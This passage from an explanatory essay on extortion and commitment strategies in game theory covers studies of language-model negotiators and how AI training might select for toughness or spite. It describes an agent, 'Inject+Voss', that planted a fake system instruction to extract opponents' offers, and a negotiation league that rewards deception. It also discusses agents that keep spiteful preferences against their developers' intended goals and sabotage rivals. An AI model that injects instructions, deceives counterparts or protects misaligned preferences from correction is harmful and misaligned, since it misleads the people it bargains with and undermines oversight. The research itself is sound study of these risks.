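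Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix the ratio between the two players' surpluses. A player's surplus is her average payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection. An extortioner follows a rule that keeps her surplus at a chosen multiple of her opponent's. The opponent can change the size of both surpluses, but not the ratio between them.

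### How the rule works

An extortioner only has to remember the last round. The table gives one rule that enforces a multiple of 3.

| Last round | Her surplus | His surplus | Hers minus 3 times his | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 85% |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 50% |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

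The last column is the fourth column divided by 26, plus 1 if she has just cooperated. After both cooperate, for example, it is 1 − 4/26, or 85 per cent.

Each round therefore moves her probability of cooperating up or down according to whether her surplus was more or less than three times his. A probability can't keep rising or falling for ever, so over a long game these changes must average zero. Her average surplus is then exactly three times his, whatever he does.

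If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 64 per cent of rounds. She earns 3.73 on average and he earns 1.91, so their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91. If he always defects, she soon stops cooperating and both earn 1. His best reply is to cooperate every time, even though she doesn't. Two extortioners earn only 1 each against each other, because each can have three times the other's surplus only if both surpluses are zero.

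A higher multiple gives her more, but by less and less. The table shows what each earns if he always cooperates.

| Multiple | Extortioner | Opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |

However high the multiple, she can't earn more than 4.33. As she approaches that limit, he has almost nothing to gain from cooperating.

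### Opponents who adjust and opponents who refuse

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent, one of which simply adjusts his behaviour to raise his own score. They simulated ten such opponents against an extortioner with a multiple of 5, each taking small steps that increased his payoff. All ten ended up giving her the maximum score of 3.94 and getting 1.59 themselves. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens, but they did prove that such an opponent gains no advantage by remembering more rounds or by changing his strategy quickly. They suggest that she keep her rule unchanged against him.

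The other kind of opponent realises that she might change her rule. He can defect until she accepts a lower multiple, which turns the game into an ultimatum game. With a multiple of 3, he loses 0.91 a round by refusing and she loses 2.73, so refusing is like rejecting an offer of a quarter of the pie. If she will never change her rule, a selfish opponent gains nothing by refusing. A spiteful opponent with an α below −1/3 would refuse anyway, because he values her loss more than he minds his own.

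### When extortion spreads

Press and Dyson considered two players, and Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, asked what happens when selection acts on whole populations. In their main example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so each earns 2 from mutual cooperation and nothing from mutual defection. The extortioners use strategies that ensure they earn twice as much as the other player.

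One of their rivals is a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. The player on the left earns the following on average.

| Own strategy | Opponent is an extortioner | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent uses win-stay, lose-shift | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 2.29 | 0.84 | 0 |
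| Always cooperates | 1.14 | 2 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.42 | 2.50 | 2 | −0.50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 3 | 1.50 | 0 |

An extortioner never earns less than her opponent, but that isn't enough for her type to take over. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often and earn nothing from those meetings, just like greedy players in the Nash demand game. In a population of extortioners, even an unconditional cooperator does better than they do. If these are the only two types, the population settles at one extortioner for every four cooperators, and both types average 1.83. A newcomer who always defects would earn 2.4 in that population, so the mixture doesn't last.

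Extortion does better in very small populations, where a player's advantage over a single opponent matters more. In a population of only extortioners and players who use win-stay, lose-shift, the extortioners always earn less if the population is larger than the multiple plus one, which is 3 for a multiple of 2 and 11 for a multiple of 10. Hilbe and colleagues ran simulations in which players could adopt any rule based on the last round. Populations spent more time near extortion than chance would explain only when they had no more than about ten members. Larger populations cooperated more and earned more.

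In larger populations, extortion can still help cooperation get started. Players who use win-stay, lose-shift can't invade a population of defectors, because they lose 0.5 a round against them. Extortioners earn the same as defectors, so they can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then spread, since it earns 0.42 from extortioners, while extortioners earn nothing from each other. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, provides a slightly better route out of defection. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) compares extortion to a Trojan horse in populations where players interact only with their neighbours.

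The outcome is different when extortioners and their opponents belong to separate populations, such as animals and the microbes that live inside them. Extortioners then never meet each other. But once they have made their opponents always cooperate, they can earn more by defecting (3 instead of 2.29). If they do, their opponents stop cooperating too.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with 20 microbes. All of them cooperated at first. When hosts and microbes evolved at the same rate, both ended up always defecting. When the microbes evolved 200 times as fast, they gained at first by cooperating less, but the hosts then evolved extortion and the microbes went back to cooperating. The hosts' surplus ended up more than ten times as large as the microbes'. These two cases are too far apart to show how much slower the hosts must evolve to gain this advantage.

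### People against extortioners

Real people might refuse extortion out of anger, or in the hope of changing the other player's behaviour. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes experiments in which people played against computer programs that used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. A generous player accepts the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff. With a multiple of 3, for instance, the generous player falls 0.3 short when the opponent falls 0.1 short.

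Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

This fits Press and Dyson's distinction, since there is little point in trying to teach a program that won't change. It is weaker evidence about extortion between people, who may hope that refusing will lead to a better offer. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), opponents find it harder to discipline an extortioner who gets an extra reward for being more competitive. Opponents may do better with a fixed rule of their own, and *Outlearning extortioners*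 (2023) argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

A player who can influence how an opponent learns can use that influence to encourage cooperation instead of extorting. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of learner. A selfish learner adopts any small change of strategy that raises his own payoff. The second kind tries to reduce the difference between the two players' payoffs when that difference is large, and to raise their total when the difference is small. In simulations where cooperating cost 1 and gave the other player 2, only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating. When the second kind of learner replaced one of the two, most pairs ended up cooperating.

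Starting from mutual defection, she first cooperates occasionally, even though this lowers her own payoff. She then makes her cooperation depend on his, until he gains from cooperating too. An extortioner can influence a selfish learner just as much, but uses that influence to keep most of the gain.

McAvoy and colleagues then had different learning rules compete. Selfish learning did best when players switched learning rules about as often as they switched strategies. When they switched learning rules more slowly, other rules regularly invaded, because players using them had time to benefit from their effect on opponents. The researchers also analysed a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment with people and found that selfish learning couldn't explain how participants behaved when fairness conflicted with maximising their own payoff.

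### Why slowness can work as a commitment

The hosts in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation kept extorting because they were slow to change. The Red Queen hypothesis holds that species must evolve quickly to keep up with others, but Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, had already described an exception. Among species that benefit from each other, evolving slowly can be an advantage.

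*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) models two large populations whose members meet, and each either insists on the larger share or gives way. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the member of population 1.

| | Population 2 gives way | Population 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 gives way | *k*, *k* | 1, 2 |
| Population 1 insists | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

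Insisting pays as long as the share of the other population that insists is below

(2 − *k*)/(3 − *k*)

Suppose two players who both give way split a pie of 3 equally, so that *k* is 1.5. Insisting is then better than giving way only if less than a third of the other population insists. If half of each population insists at first, members of both do better by giving way. The population that adapts faster shifts towards giving way sooner. Once fewer than a third of its members insist, insisting becomes the better choice for the slower population, whose members end up with 2 each while members of the faster one get 1.

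In a book chapter published in the same year, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that a slowly evolving species can commit to threats and bargain more effectively because it can't change its behaviour quickly. The slower population gains this advantage without making any choice, unlike Schelling's house buyer, who deliberately committed himself by making a bet.

### When speed wins instead

Now suppose that *k* is 0.5, perhaps because neither player does an essential job when both give way. Insisting is then the better choice until 60 per cent of the other population insists. If both populations again start at one half, members of both gain by insisting. The faster population passes 60 per cent first, and members of the slower one then do better by giving way. This resembles the commitment race in Chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

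Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the advantage switches between the slower and faster populations at *k* = 1. In the extreme case where the faster population adjusts completely before the slower one changes at all, the slower population gets the larger share from a fraction 1/(3 − *k*) of starting points. This is two-thirds when *k* is 1.5 and 40 per cent when *k* is 0.5. In Skyrms's model, two modest players each get a third of the pie and leave the rest unclaimed. This corresponds to *k* = 1, so speed would favour neither side.

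In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, populations stay at whichever outcome they reach. Veller and colleagues added mutation and chance, which occasionally move finite populations from one outcome to the other, and found that the long-run effect of slow adaptation could be the opposite of the short-run effect. When *k* is 1.5, a population usually loses the larger share because its own members start giving way by chance, which reduces their payoff only from 2 to 1.5. Weak selection corrects such changes less reliably, so a population that adapts slowly because selection is weak tends to lose its advantage. When *k* is 0.5, the change usually starts in the population that has been giving way, and weak selection there helps it escape.

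Small differences in the strength of selection can have large effects. With two populations of 100, Veller and colleagues raised the strength of selection in one from 0.15 to 0.16. The ratio of the time that population spent with the larger share to the time it spent with the smaller one rose by 35 per cent when *k* was 1.5 and fell by 30 per cent when *k* was 0.8. Differences in generation time or mutation rate had almost no effect in the long run. But populations may never reach the long run, which took roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations in populations of 50 and would take far longer in large populations under strong selection.

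Other changes to the model also reverse the effect. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, the slower species has the advantage when individuals interact in pairs, but the faster one does when they interact in groups of five. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could shift the advantage in either direction. Veller and colleagues found no advantage in being slow when one side's gain is always the other's loss, as with a parasite and its host.

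### Groups of unequal size

In Veller and colleagues' model, a smaller population evolves more slowly because chance has more influence on which types survive. When *k* is 1.5, being smaller is therefore an advantage in the short run but a slight disadvantage in the long run.

When people learn from experience, the smaller group may instead adapt faster. Suppose 10 members of a minority and 90 members of a majority trade in random pairs, and people learn how to treat the other group only by dealing with it. A minority member meets someone from the majority in 91 per cent of encounters, while a majority member meets someone from the minority in only 10 per cent, so members of the minority learn nine times as fast. If *k* is 1.5, they are more likely to learn to give way before the majority has changed much. If *k* is 0.5, they are more likely to learn to insist. The minority's disadvantage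 in the first case can arise without prejudice or any difference in bargaining skill, but only if people treat the two groups differently.

### When today's deal sets tomorrow's starting point

In these models, a bargainer gives way because doing so leaves them better off at the time. Players who look ahead might resist if a concession now would weaken their position later. This is why fair demands can last in Harry Pei's model in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, even though players who commit themselves claim everything if they bargain only once.

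In each period, a player either stays flexible or pays to commit to a demand of at least half the pie. Incompatible demands destroy that period's pie. A demand for 0.8 of the pie succeeds only against a flexible opponent, who would also yield to a demand for all of it, so asking for less is no safer. Two demands for exactly half are compatible, but a player facing such a demand can stay flexible, save the cost of committing and still get half. The committed player would then do better to demand the whole pie.

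Repetition helps only because each agreement sets the status quo for the next bargain. A flexible player who faces a demand for everything loses both the current pie and a good starting point for future bargains. Players must be patient enough for this future loss to outweigh the disadvantage of committing.

Suppose committing costs 0.01 of the pie, each player values the next period 1 per cent less than the current one, and the status quo is an equal split. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, each player commits to half about 99 per cent of the time and stays flexible about 1 per cent of the time. Each claims the whole pie about once in 5,000 periods. A flexible player who faces that claim loses future payoffs worth about 49 pies, so the expected loss from staying flexible is about 0.01, the same as the cost of committing.

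Players average about 0.49 each per period and so waste only about 2 per cent of the pie, nearly all of it on the cost of committing. The small risk of a greedy demand keeps flexible players rare here, whereas in Ellingsen's fair population nothing stopped them from becoming common enough for greedy demands to return.

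## Evidence from software and language-model negotiators

An experiment can test whether toughness lasts among artificial bargainers only if successful bargainers can spread and their opponents can respond. Recent contests between negotiating agents rank the entrants but don't let the winners multiply. Experiments that do let winners multiply have mostly used simpler games than bargaining. The studies also differ in whether they define success as earning a lot or earning more than a rival, and in how much a bargainer loses when a deal fails.

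### Bargaining programs before language models

Around 2000, David van Bragt, Enrico Gerding and Han La Poutré began using simulated evolution to study bargaining, in work that includes *Equilibrium Selection In Evolutionary Bargaining Models*. In a 2001 paper, van Bragt and La Poutré made evolving programs negotiate with a variety of opponents, and in 2003 they argued that negotiating agents should be adaptive.

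Since 2010, researchers have also entered hand-written programs in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites Baarslag and colleagues (2013) as the record of the first competition. It also describes the rules that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings introduced in 1998, which calculate a program's next offer from the deadline and the opponent's behaviour. Under these rules, a tough program concedes slowly or late.

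According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), the competing programs meet in a round-robin tournament with fixed deadlines and private preferences, and the organisers used to score each program by its average utility. A program therefore gained nothing directly from an opponent's loss, although harming a close rival could still improve its rank.

Programs can adjust to an opponent during a negotiation, but their designers can't respond to the results until the next competition. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) notes that the competitors change every year, and that highly specialised agents perform unpredictably outside familiar settings. A tough program that wins one year might therefore do badly against later entrants designed in response to its success.

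*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) also raises the problem that each session is an isolated negotiation between two agents or among a small fixed group. In a market, a buyer who gets a poor offer from a tough seller can go to another seller. Some newer contests are closer to a market. The 2025 competition included supply chains in which agents conduct several negotiations at once, as Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. An agent with other negotiations open usually has less to lose when one of them fails.

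ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* rewards agents for deceiving their opponents as well as for the deals they make. A program that does well there may therefore be good at hiding its preferences without being any less willing to concede.

### A competition between language-model negotiators

In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a competition in which people wrote prompts, or instructions, for language-model negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 participants from more than 40 countries produced 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. OpenAI provided access to the model, which newer ones have long since replaced.

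In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each type of negotiation. One type was about the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The others were about a rental contract and a job offer, where both sides could gain by conceding on the issues they cared about least.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt's warmth and dominance from 0 to 100. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic, while dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. An agent could have both, and the researchers found no significant interaction between the two.

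Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmer agents reached deals more often. When failed negotiations were included, these agents also claimed more value in the chair negotiation and earned more points in the two contract negotiations. Among contract negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warmer agents earned fewer points, so their overall advantage there came from avoiding breakdowns.

Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal. In the chair negotiation, they also claimed more value when the analysis included failed negotiations. This result is useful because the large advantage that Petrowsky and colleagues found for ambitious first offers among human negotiators applied only to talks that ended in a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe dominant agents as more prone to breakdowns, and found that they had longer conversations, which were associated with failure. But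 they report no significant effect of dominance on outcomes other than the value an agent claimed.

Dominant and warm agents can do almost equally well. Suppose a dominant agent gets 60 per cent of the gains from each deal and reaches a deal 80 per cent of the time, while a warm agent gets 50 per cent and reaches a deal 95 per cent of the time. The dominant agent then averages 48 per cent of the possible gains per negotiation, and the warm agent 47.5 per cent. If the dominant agent reached a deal only 79 per cent of the time, the warm agent would do better.

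MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entrant called "The Art of the Deal", whose designer told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away, so it struggled to claim value. The designer of "Therapist 2.0" told it to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible, and it did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

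Another successful entrant, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers from first to last, with an assurance that the answers would stay hidden. The agent was one of the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left on opponents, which also counted towards the overall result. Its success depended on a security weakness, so it is weak evidence about whether toughness works.

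These results are associations. Participants chose their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may also have been better at designing agents. But each agent negotiated with many opponents, so a few unusually generous or difficult ones can't explain the pattern.

The competition also tested each agent only against this particular set of entrants. Participants received feedback after a preliminary round and could revise their prompts before the final, but successful prompts didn't multiply, and other designers didn't get repeated chances to respond to them. The agents didn't remember earlier encounters. If most of the agents had been dominant, negotiations might have broken down much more often, as they do among Ellingsen's greedy players.

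### Firm instructions and real commitments

The dominance score measures how firm an agent's instructions are, not whether the agent can give way. An agent told to be ruthless may still accept a poor offer at the end, and its opponent can't read its prompt to find out. Schelling's house buyer gained because the seller could see that the buyer would lose money by paying more. Opponents of "The Art of the Deal" saw only a ruthless style, and many left instead of conceding.

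A price limit in a prompt isn't a commitment if the agent can ignore it. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000, but whose agent agreed to pay $900. To commit to paying no more than $500, the buyer would have needed to prevent the agent from accepting a higher price and give the seller a way to check this.

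Negotiators can also get better terms through skill. In the retail negotiations that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than they would have if the two agents had been equally capable. A seller's agent could achieve this without being stubborn, by choosing better arguments or judging the buyer's limit more accurately.

In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side may stay even if the other treats it badly. Ellingsen's model has the same feature, since a responsive player who refuses a greedy demand gets nothing. Small suppliers may often be in a similar position when they bargain with large companies' agents. MIT Sloan names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the companies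 that already use agents to handle supplier deals.

### Aggressive strategies under selection

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, did let successful strategies spread, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than a negotiation. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, to write strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. For each attitude and style of prompt, they collected 25 strategies and had ChatGPT-4o turn them into programs.

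Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. The programs could react to their opponent's moves but couldn't rewrite themselves, so an aggressive program was committed to its rule in a way that an agent with a ruthless prompt is not. The programs also couldn't read each other's code, so a program could learn its opponent's rule only by playing against it.

With the simplest prompt, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned the following per round, on average.

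| Own attitude | Opponent is cooperative | Opponent is neutral | Opponent is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

An aggressive strategy earns 2.09 against a cooperative opponent, which earns only 1.55. It beats its opponent but earns less than two cooperative strategies playing each other, which earn 3.00 each.

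Willis and colleagues then simulated populations of 12 players. Each player had one attitude and used a randomly chosen strategy of that kind in every match. After everyone had played everyone else, the simulation selected one player, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and replaced a randomly chosen player with a copy of it. This continued until only one attitude was left.

When the population of 12 started with four players of each attitude, aggression took over in 14 per cent of runs, much less than the 33 per cent that chance would produce. When eight players started out aggressive, it took over in 66 per cent of runs, almost exactly its starting share of 67 per cent.

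The payoff table explains the difference. In the equal mixture, aggressive players average 2.08 per round and the others 2.47. With eight aggressive players, all three types average 1.94, so selection favours none of them. With ten aggressive players and one of each other type, the aggressive players average 1.88 and the others 1.68. The cooperative and neutral players need enough partners of their own kind to make up for what they lose to aggressive ones.

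Selection on relative payoff could have changed this result. Suppose selection subtracted a fraction β of the opponent's payoff from each player's own, as in Morgan and Steiglitz's version of the replicator dynamic. In a cooperative population, an aggressive newcomer would then score 2.09 − 1.55β and the others 3.00 − 3.00β, so the newcomer would spread if β were above about 0.63. Playing in a population of 12 has the same effect as a β of 1/11, or about 0.09, so total payoff decided the outcome almost entirely.

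Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies were less effective. With the same prompt, they earned 1.42 against cooperative strategies, which earned 1.41. Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude's strategies, unlike ChatGPT-4o's, often compared their own running total with the opponent's, but this evidently didn't help them get ahead.

The researchers also asked the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies. This raised the payoff of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies against cooperative ones from 2.09 to 2.57. Willis and colleagues warn that such improvements could make aggression more viable, but the rewritten strategies earned more partly because they were no longer very aggressive. They cooperated more, and their cooperative opponents' payoff rose from 1.55 to 2.53.

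Neutral strategies behaved much like cooperative ones. Both usually cooperated first and then responded in kind, so an aggressive player often met retaliation, whereas Ellingsen's greedy players would have met a concession. Willis and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align the models with human values may have made them inclined to cooperate.

### The same test on newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four later models and 500 simulations per condition instead of 100. The developers of all four have since released newer models. The table shows how often aggression took over with the simplest prompt. In the columns marked "with errors", each move had a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite.

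| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at first | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive at first | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

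None of these figures is higher than chance would produce. Errors make aggressive takeovers more common in most cases. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because errors disguise aggression, as a player can't tell whether an opponent defected deliberately. But errors mostly seem to weaken the selection against aggression without giving aggression an advantage.

The newer models' aggressive strategies also failed to exploit their opponents. Those from GPT-5.4 Mini almost never cooperated, and both they and their cooperative opponents earned about 1.08. Those from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated with cooperative opponents in 63 per cent of rounds, and both sides earned 2.40. With this prompt, the aggressive and cooperative players earned almost the same payoff for all four models, so even selection on relative payoff would have favoured aggression very little.

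Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception when the prompt described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, instead of a game. Its aggressive strategies then earned 1.80 against cooperative ones, which earned 0.99. With errors, aggression took over in 77 per cent of the populations that began with eight aggressive players, and in 40 per cent of those that began with four. Both figures are higher than chance would likely produce in 500 runs. A model that appears safe under one description of a situation can therefore exploit its opponents under another.

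Zúñiga Bolívar found bigger differences between developers than between generations of models, and reports that a study by Payne and Alloui-Cros also found Gemini to be aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative. However, some of the change from the original results could reflect how well the models write code. In the newer experiment, models from each developer turned their own strategies into programs, whereas in the original ChatGPT-4o did this for both models.

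### Selfishness in larger groups

Retaliation works well between two players because it hurts only the opponent who deserves it, but in a larger group, a player who stops cooperating harms everyone. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied such groups using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models wrote 9,216 strategies, each with either a selfish or a collective attitude, for three games of 20 rounds each.

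In one of the games, each player either keeps 1 or contributes it to a fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among the group. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 of it in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players see how many others contributed in the previous round but not who they were, so they can't single out anyone who refused.

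Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. Users compared payoffs with randomly chosen peers and were more likely to copy the choice of a peer who had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone earned little. The researchers present this as the direction of selection, not as a forecast of how quickly real users would adopt selfish strategies.

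The result doesn't contradict the two-player experiments, because players in larger groups couldn't retaliate specifically against those who had been selfish. It also isn't evidence of spite, because a player who keeps the 1 benefits immediately.

Users could, however, copy a selfish setting without knowing how it worked, because they shared only their choice of model, their general instructions and how satisfied they were. Selection in this simulation acted only on results. Each user's payoff included the harm done by other selfish users, but not the harm the user's own agent did to others.

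### Contracts between models

Players can also deal with selfishness by making binding agreements. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language models in social dilemmas with several mechanisms for supporting cooperation, including contracts. It then simulated a mixed population shifting towards the better-performing models. Under these mechanisms, selection greatly increased cooperation, to 90 to 100 per cent of outcomes.

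A contract is a commitment that takes effect only if the other players agree. The commitments that help a tough bargainer don't need that agreement. Schelling's buyer, for example, bound himself before the seller could do anything about it. A model that could bind itself to a demand of 0.8 and prove it to an opponent might do much better than one that had to offer a contract, at least until its opponents gained the same ability.

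The results may also depend on how capable the models are. *CoopEval* warns that contracts could be too complicated for weaker models to reason about, especially in more complex dilemmas. The same could be true of any commitment that an opponent has to understand before giving way. If a seller's agent misses that a buyer can't pay more than $500, it will keep asking for $900 and both will lose the deal.

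### Artificial agents that reject low offers

Willis and colleagues (2026) mention a study in which Piedrahita and colleagues added costly punishment to games between language models. But there seems to be little evidence on whether selection among such models favours those that reject low offers or give up some of their own payoff to punish others.

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) uses a theoretical model to explore what might happen if artificial agents did reject low offers from people. Simulated people play the ultimatum game with each other and with a minority of artificial agents. The people tend to copy whoever earns more, while the artificial agents keep to a fixed rule. The agents are more likely to accept generous offers, and when they propose, they offer the least they estimate a person will accept.

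Without artificial agents, the simulated people end up offering nothing and accepting anything. Adding artificial agents can make them fairer to everyone, leave them selfish, or make them fair only to the agents. In the last case, they demand so much that they reject every offer from another person.

Cimpeanu and Stewart illustrate this with 100 people who have one-tenth of their encounters with artificial agents. If people reject each other's offers, nine-tenths of their bargains fail. This situation can persist because the analysis assumes that people change their behaviour in small steps. Someone who demands slightly less will get a smaller offer from the artificial agents but will still reject the offers that people make. Demanding much less would leave that person better off, so people who experimented with larger changes might escape this situation.

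The artificial agents in this model are meant to make people fairer, and their rejections of low offers help. But the agents also offer whatever a person demands, which rewards people for becoming tougher with everyone. Cimpeanu and Stewart find that the third result disappears if the agents are stricter about the offers they accept. In their example, the agents accept an offer of a quarter of the pie half of the time. If an offer must be half the pie to have the same chance of acceptance, people end up either fair to everyone or selfish.

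Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review other models in which a few agents with fixed behaviour strongly affect a population that learns. Most of this work concerns agents that always cooperate. They also point out that such models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although many may belong to the same company or act for the same interest group. If a company's agents could recognise one another, they might avoid the clashes that limit greed in Ellingsen's model and make large demands only of outsiders.

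## How AI training and deployment could select for toughness or spite

Developers run their own selection process when they train AI agents against one another or keep only the versions that perform best. Macé and colleagues consider whether this process could produce an agent with spiteful preferences. They focus on preferences because an agent has a reason to preserve them. If its preferences changed, it would be less likely to get what it wants now. A spiteful preference could therefore outlast the training that produced it, even in an agent whose developers had failed to give it the goals they intended.

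### Four routes to a spiteful agent

Spite could act as a commitment device, with a spiteful agent scoring better in training because others give in to it. Models such as Possajennikov's support this possibility, but they let players see each other's preferences. It is a conjecture that a neural network would acquire a preference for harm rather than a simple rule for rejecting low offers, and that its training partners would detect that preference.

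Harming others could also directly raise an agent's score relative to theirs, however they respond. When a developer keeps only the top scorer, selection therefore favours attacking rivals. But an agent that wanted only to win would attack them just as a spiteful one would, so which motive the network would learn is again a conjecture.

An agent trained to imitate people, or to satisfy human judges, might infer spite from their behaviour. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 psychology review by Jackson and others, which found that people who set a punishment care more about whether it matches the offence than whether it will deter future ones. In economic games, people take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again. Training data very probably contain such behaviour, but a system could copy it without acquiring a general wish to harm.

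The remaining route is faulty generalisation. Suppose agents cooperate in training because each would punish a defector for ever. If the threat always works, nobody carries it out, so a punishment that lowers the offender's payoff by 2 and one that lowers it by 2,000 lead to the same training scores. Training therefore can't correct the harsher one, and a misunderstanding after release could trigger it. This example doesn't show how often networks would learn the harsher version. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, now studies spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models as parts of "personas", or bundles of traits that tend to occur together. If such traits do arise together, training that had nothing to do with bargaining might produce spite.

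### When the highest score wins

Suppose a developer lets four agents play together and keeps the one with the highest score. Any agent can give up 1 point to take 3 points from each of the others.

| Who attacks | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | Ann |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 | Ben |
| Ann and Ben | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Ann |
| Everyone | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | Ann |

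Ben wins by attacking, but with a lower score than if he hadn't attacked. Ann can recover her place only by attacking too. If everyone attacks, the order is the same as at the start and each agent has lost 10. As discussed earlier, harming one rival does little for the attacker's standing in a large group. But this attack harms every rival, so it would work as well among 400 agents as among four.

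Selection on absolute score would penalise the attack. If the developer kept every agent that scored at least 8.5, Ben would pass with 9 if he didn't attack and fail with 8 if he did. But using raw scores isn't enough, because picking the highest one from a shared match still ranks the agents. The developer needs a fixed standard, or separate tests in which every candidate faces the same opponents and none can lower another's score. Ranking is harmless in such tests because no candidate can gain by sabotage, as when four models sit the same exam in separate rooms.

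Selecting agents on absolute scores can still favour toughness through commitment. If the test opponents give way to tough demands, a tough agent earns a higher absolute score, just as the spiteful firm owner earned more when her rival cut his output.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that selection on relative performance, or training on directly opposed objectives, could favour traits such as vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders. They also list largely unanswered questions, including whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether any difference would survive further training or appear in tasks unlike those used in training. No study yet seems to have compared the two kinds of agent directly.

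The closest evidence is indirect. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Fu and others (2023), who found that repeated play and self-criticism made language-model agents more aggressive in a simple negotiation. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models under extreme competitive pressure developed harmful adversarial behaviour, and their debates became less reliable. This behaviour was a response to the situation rather than a trait produced by selection, but it suggests that competition can bring out hostility without any change to the model.

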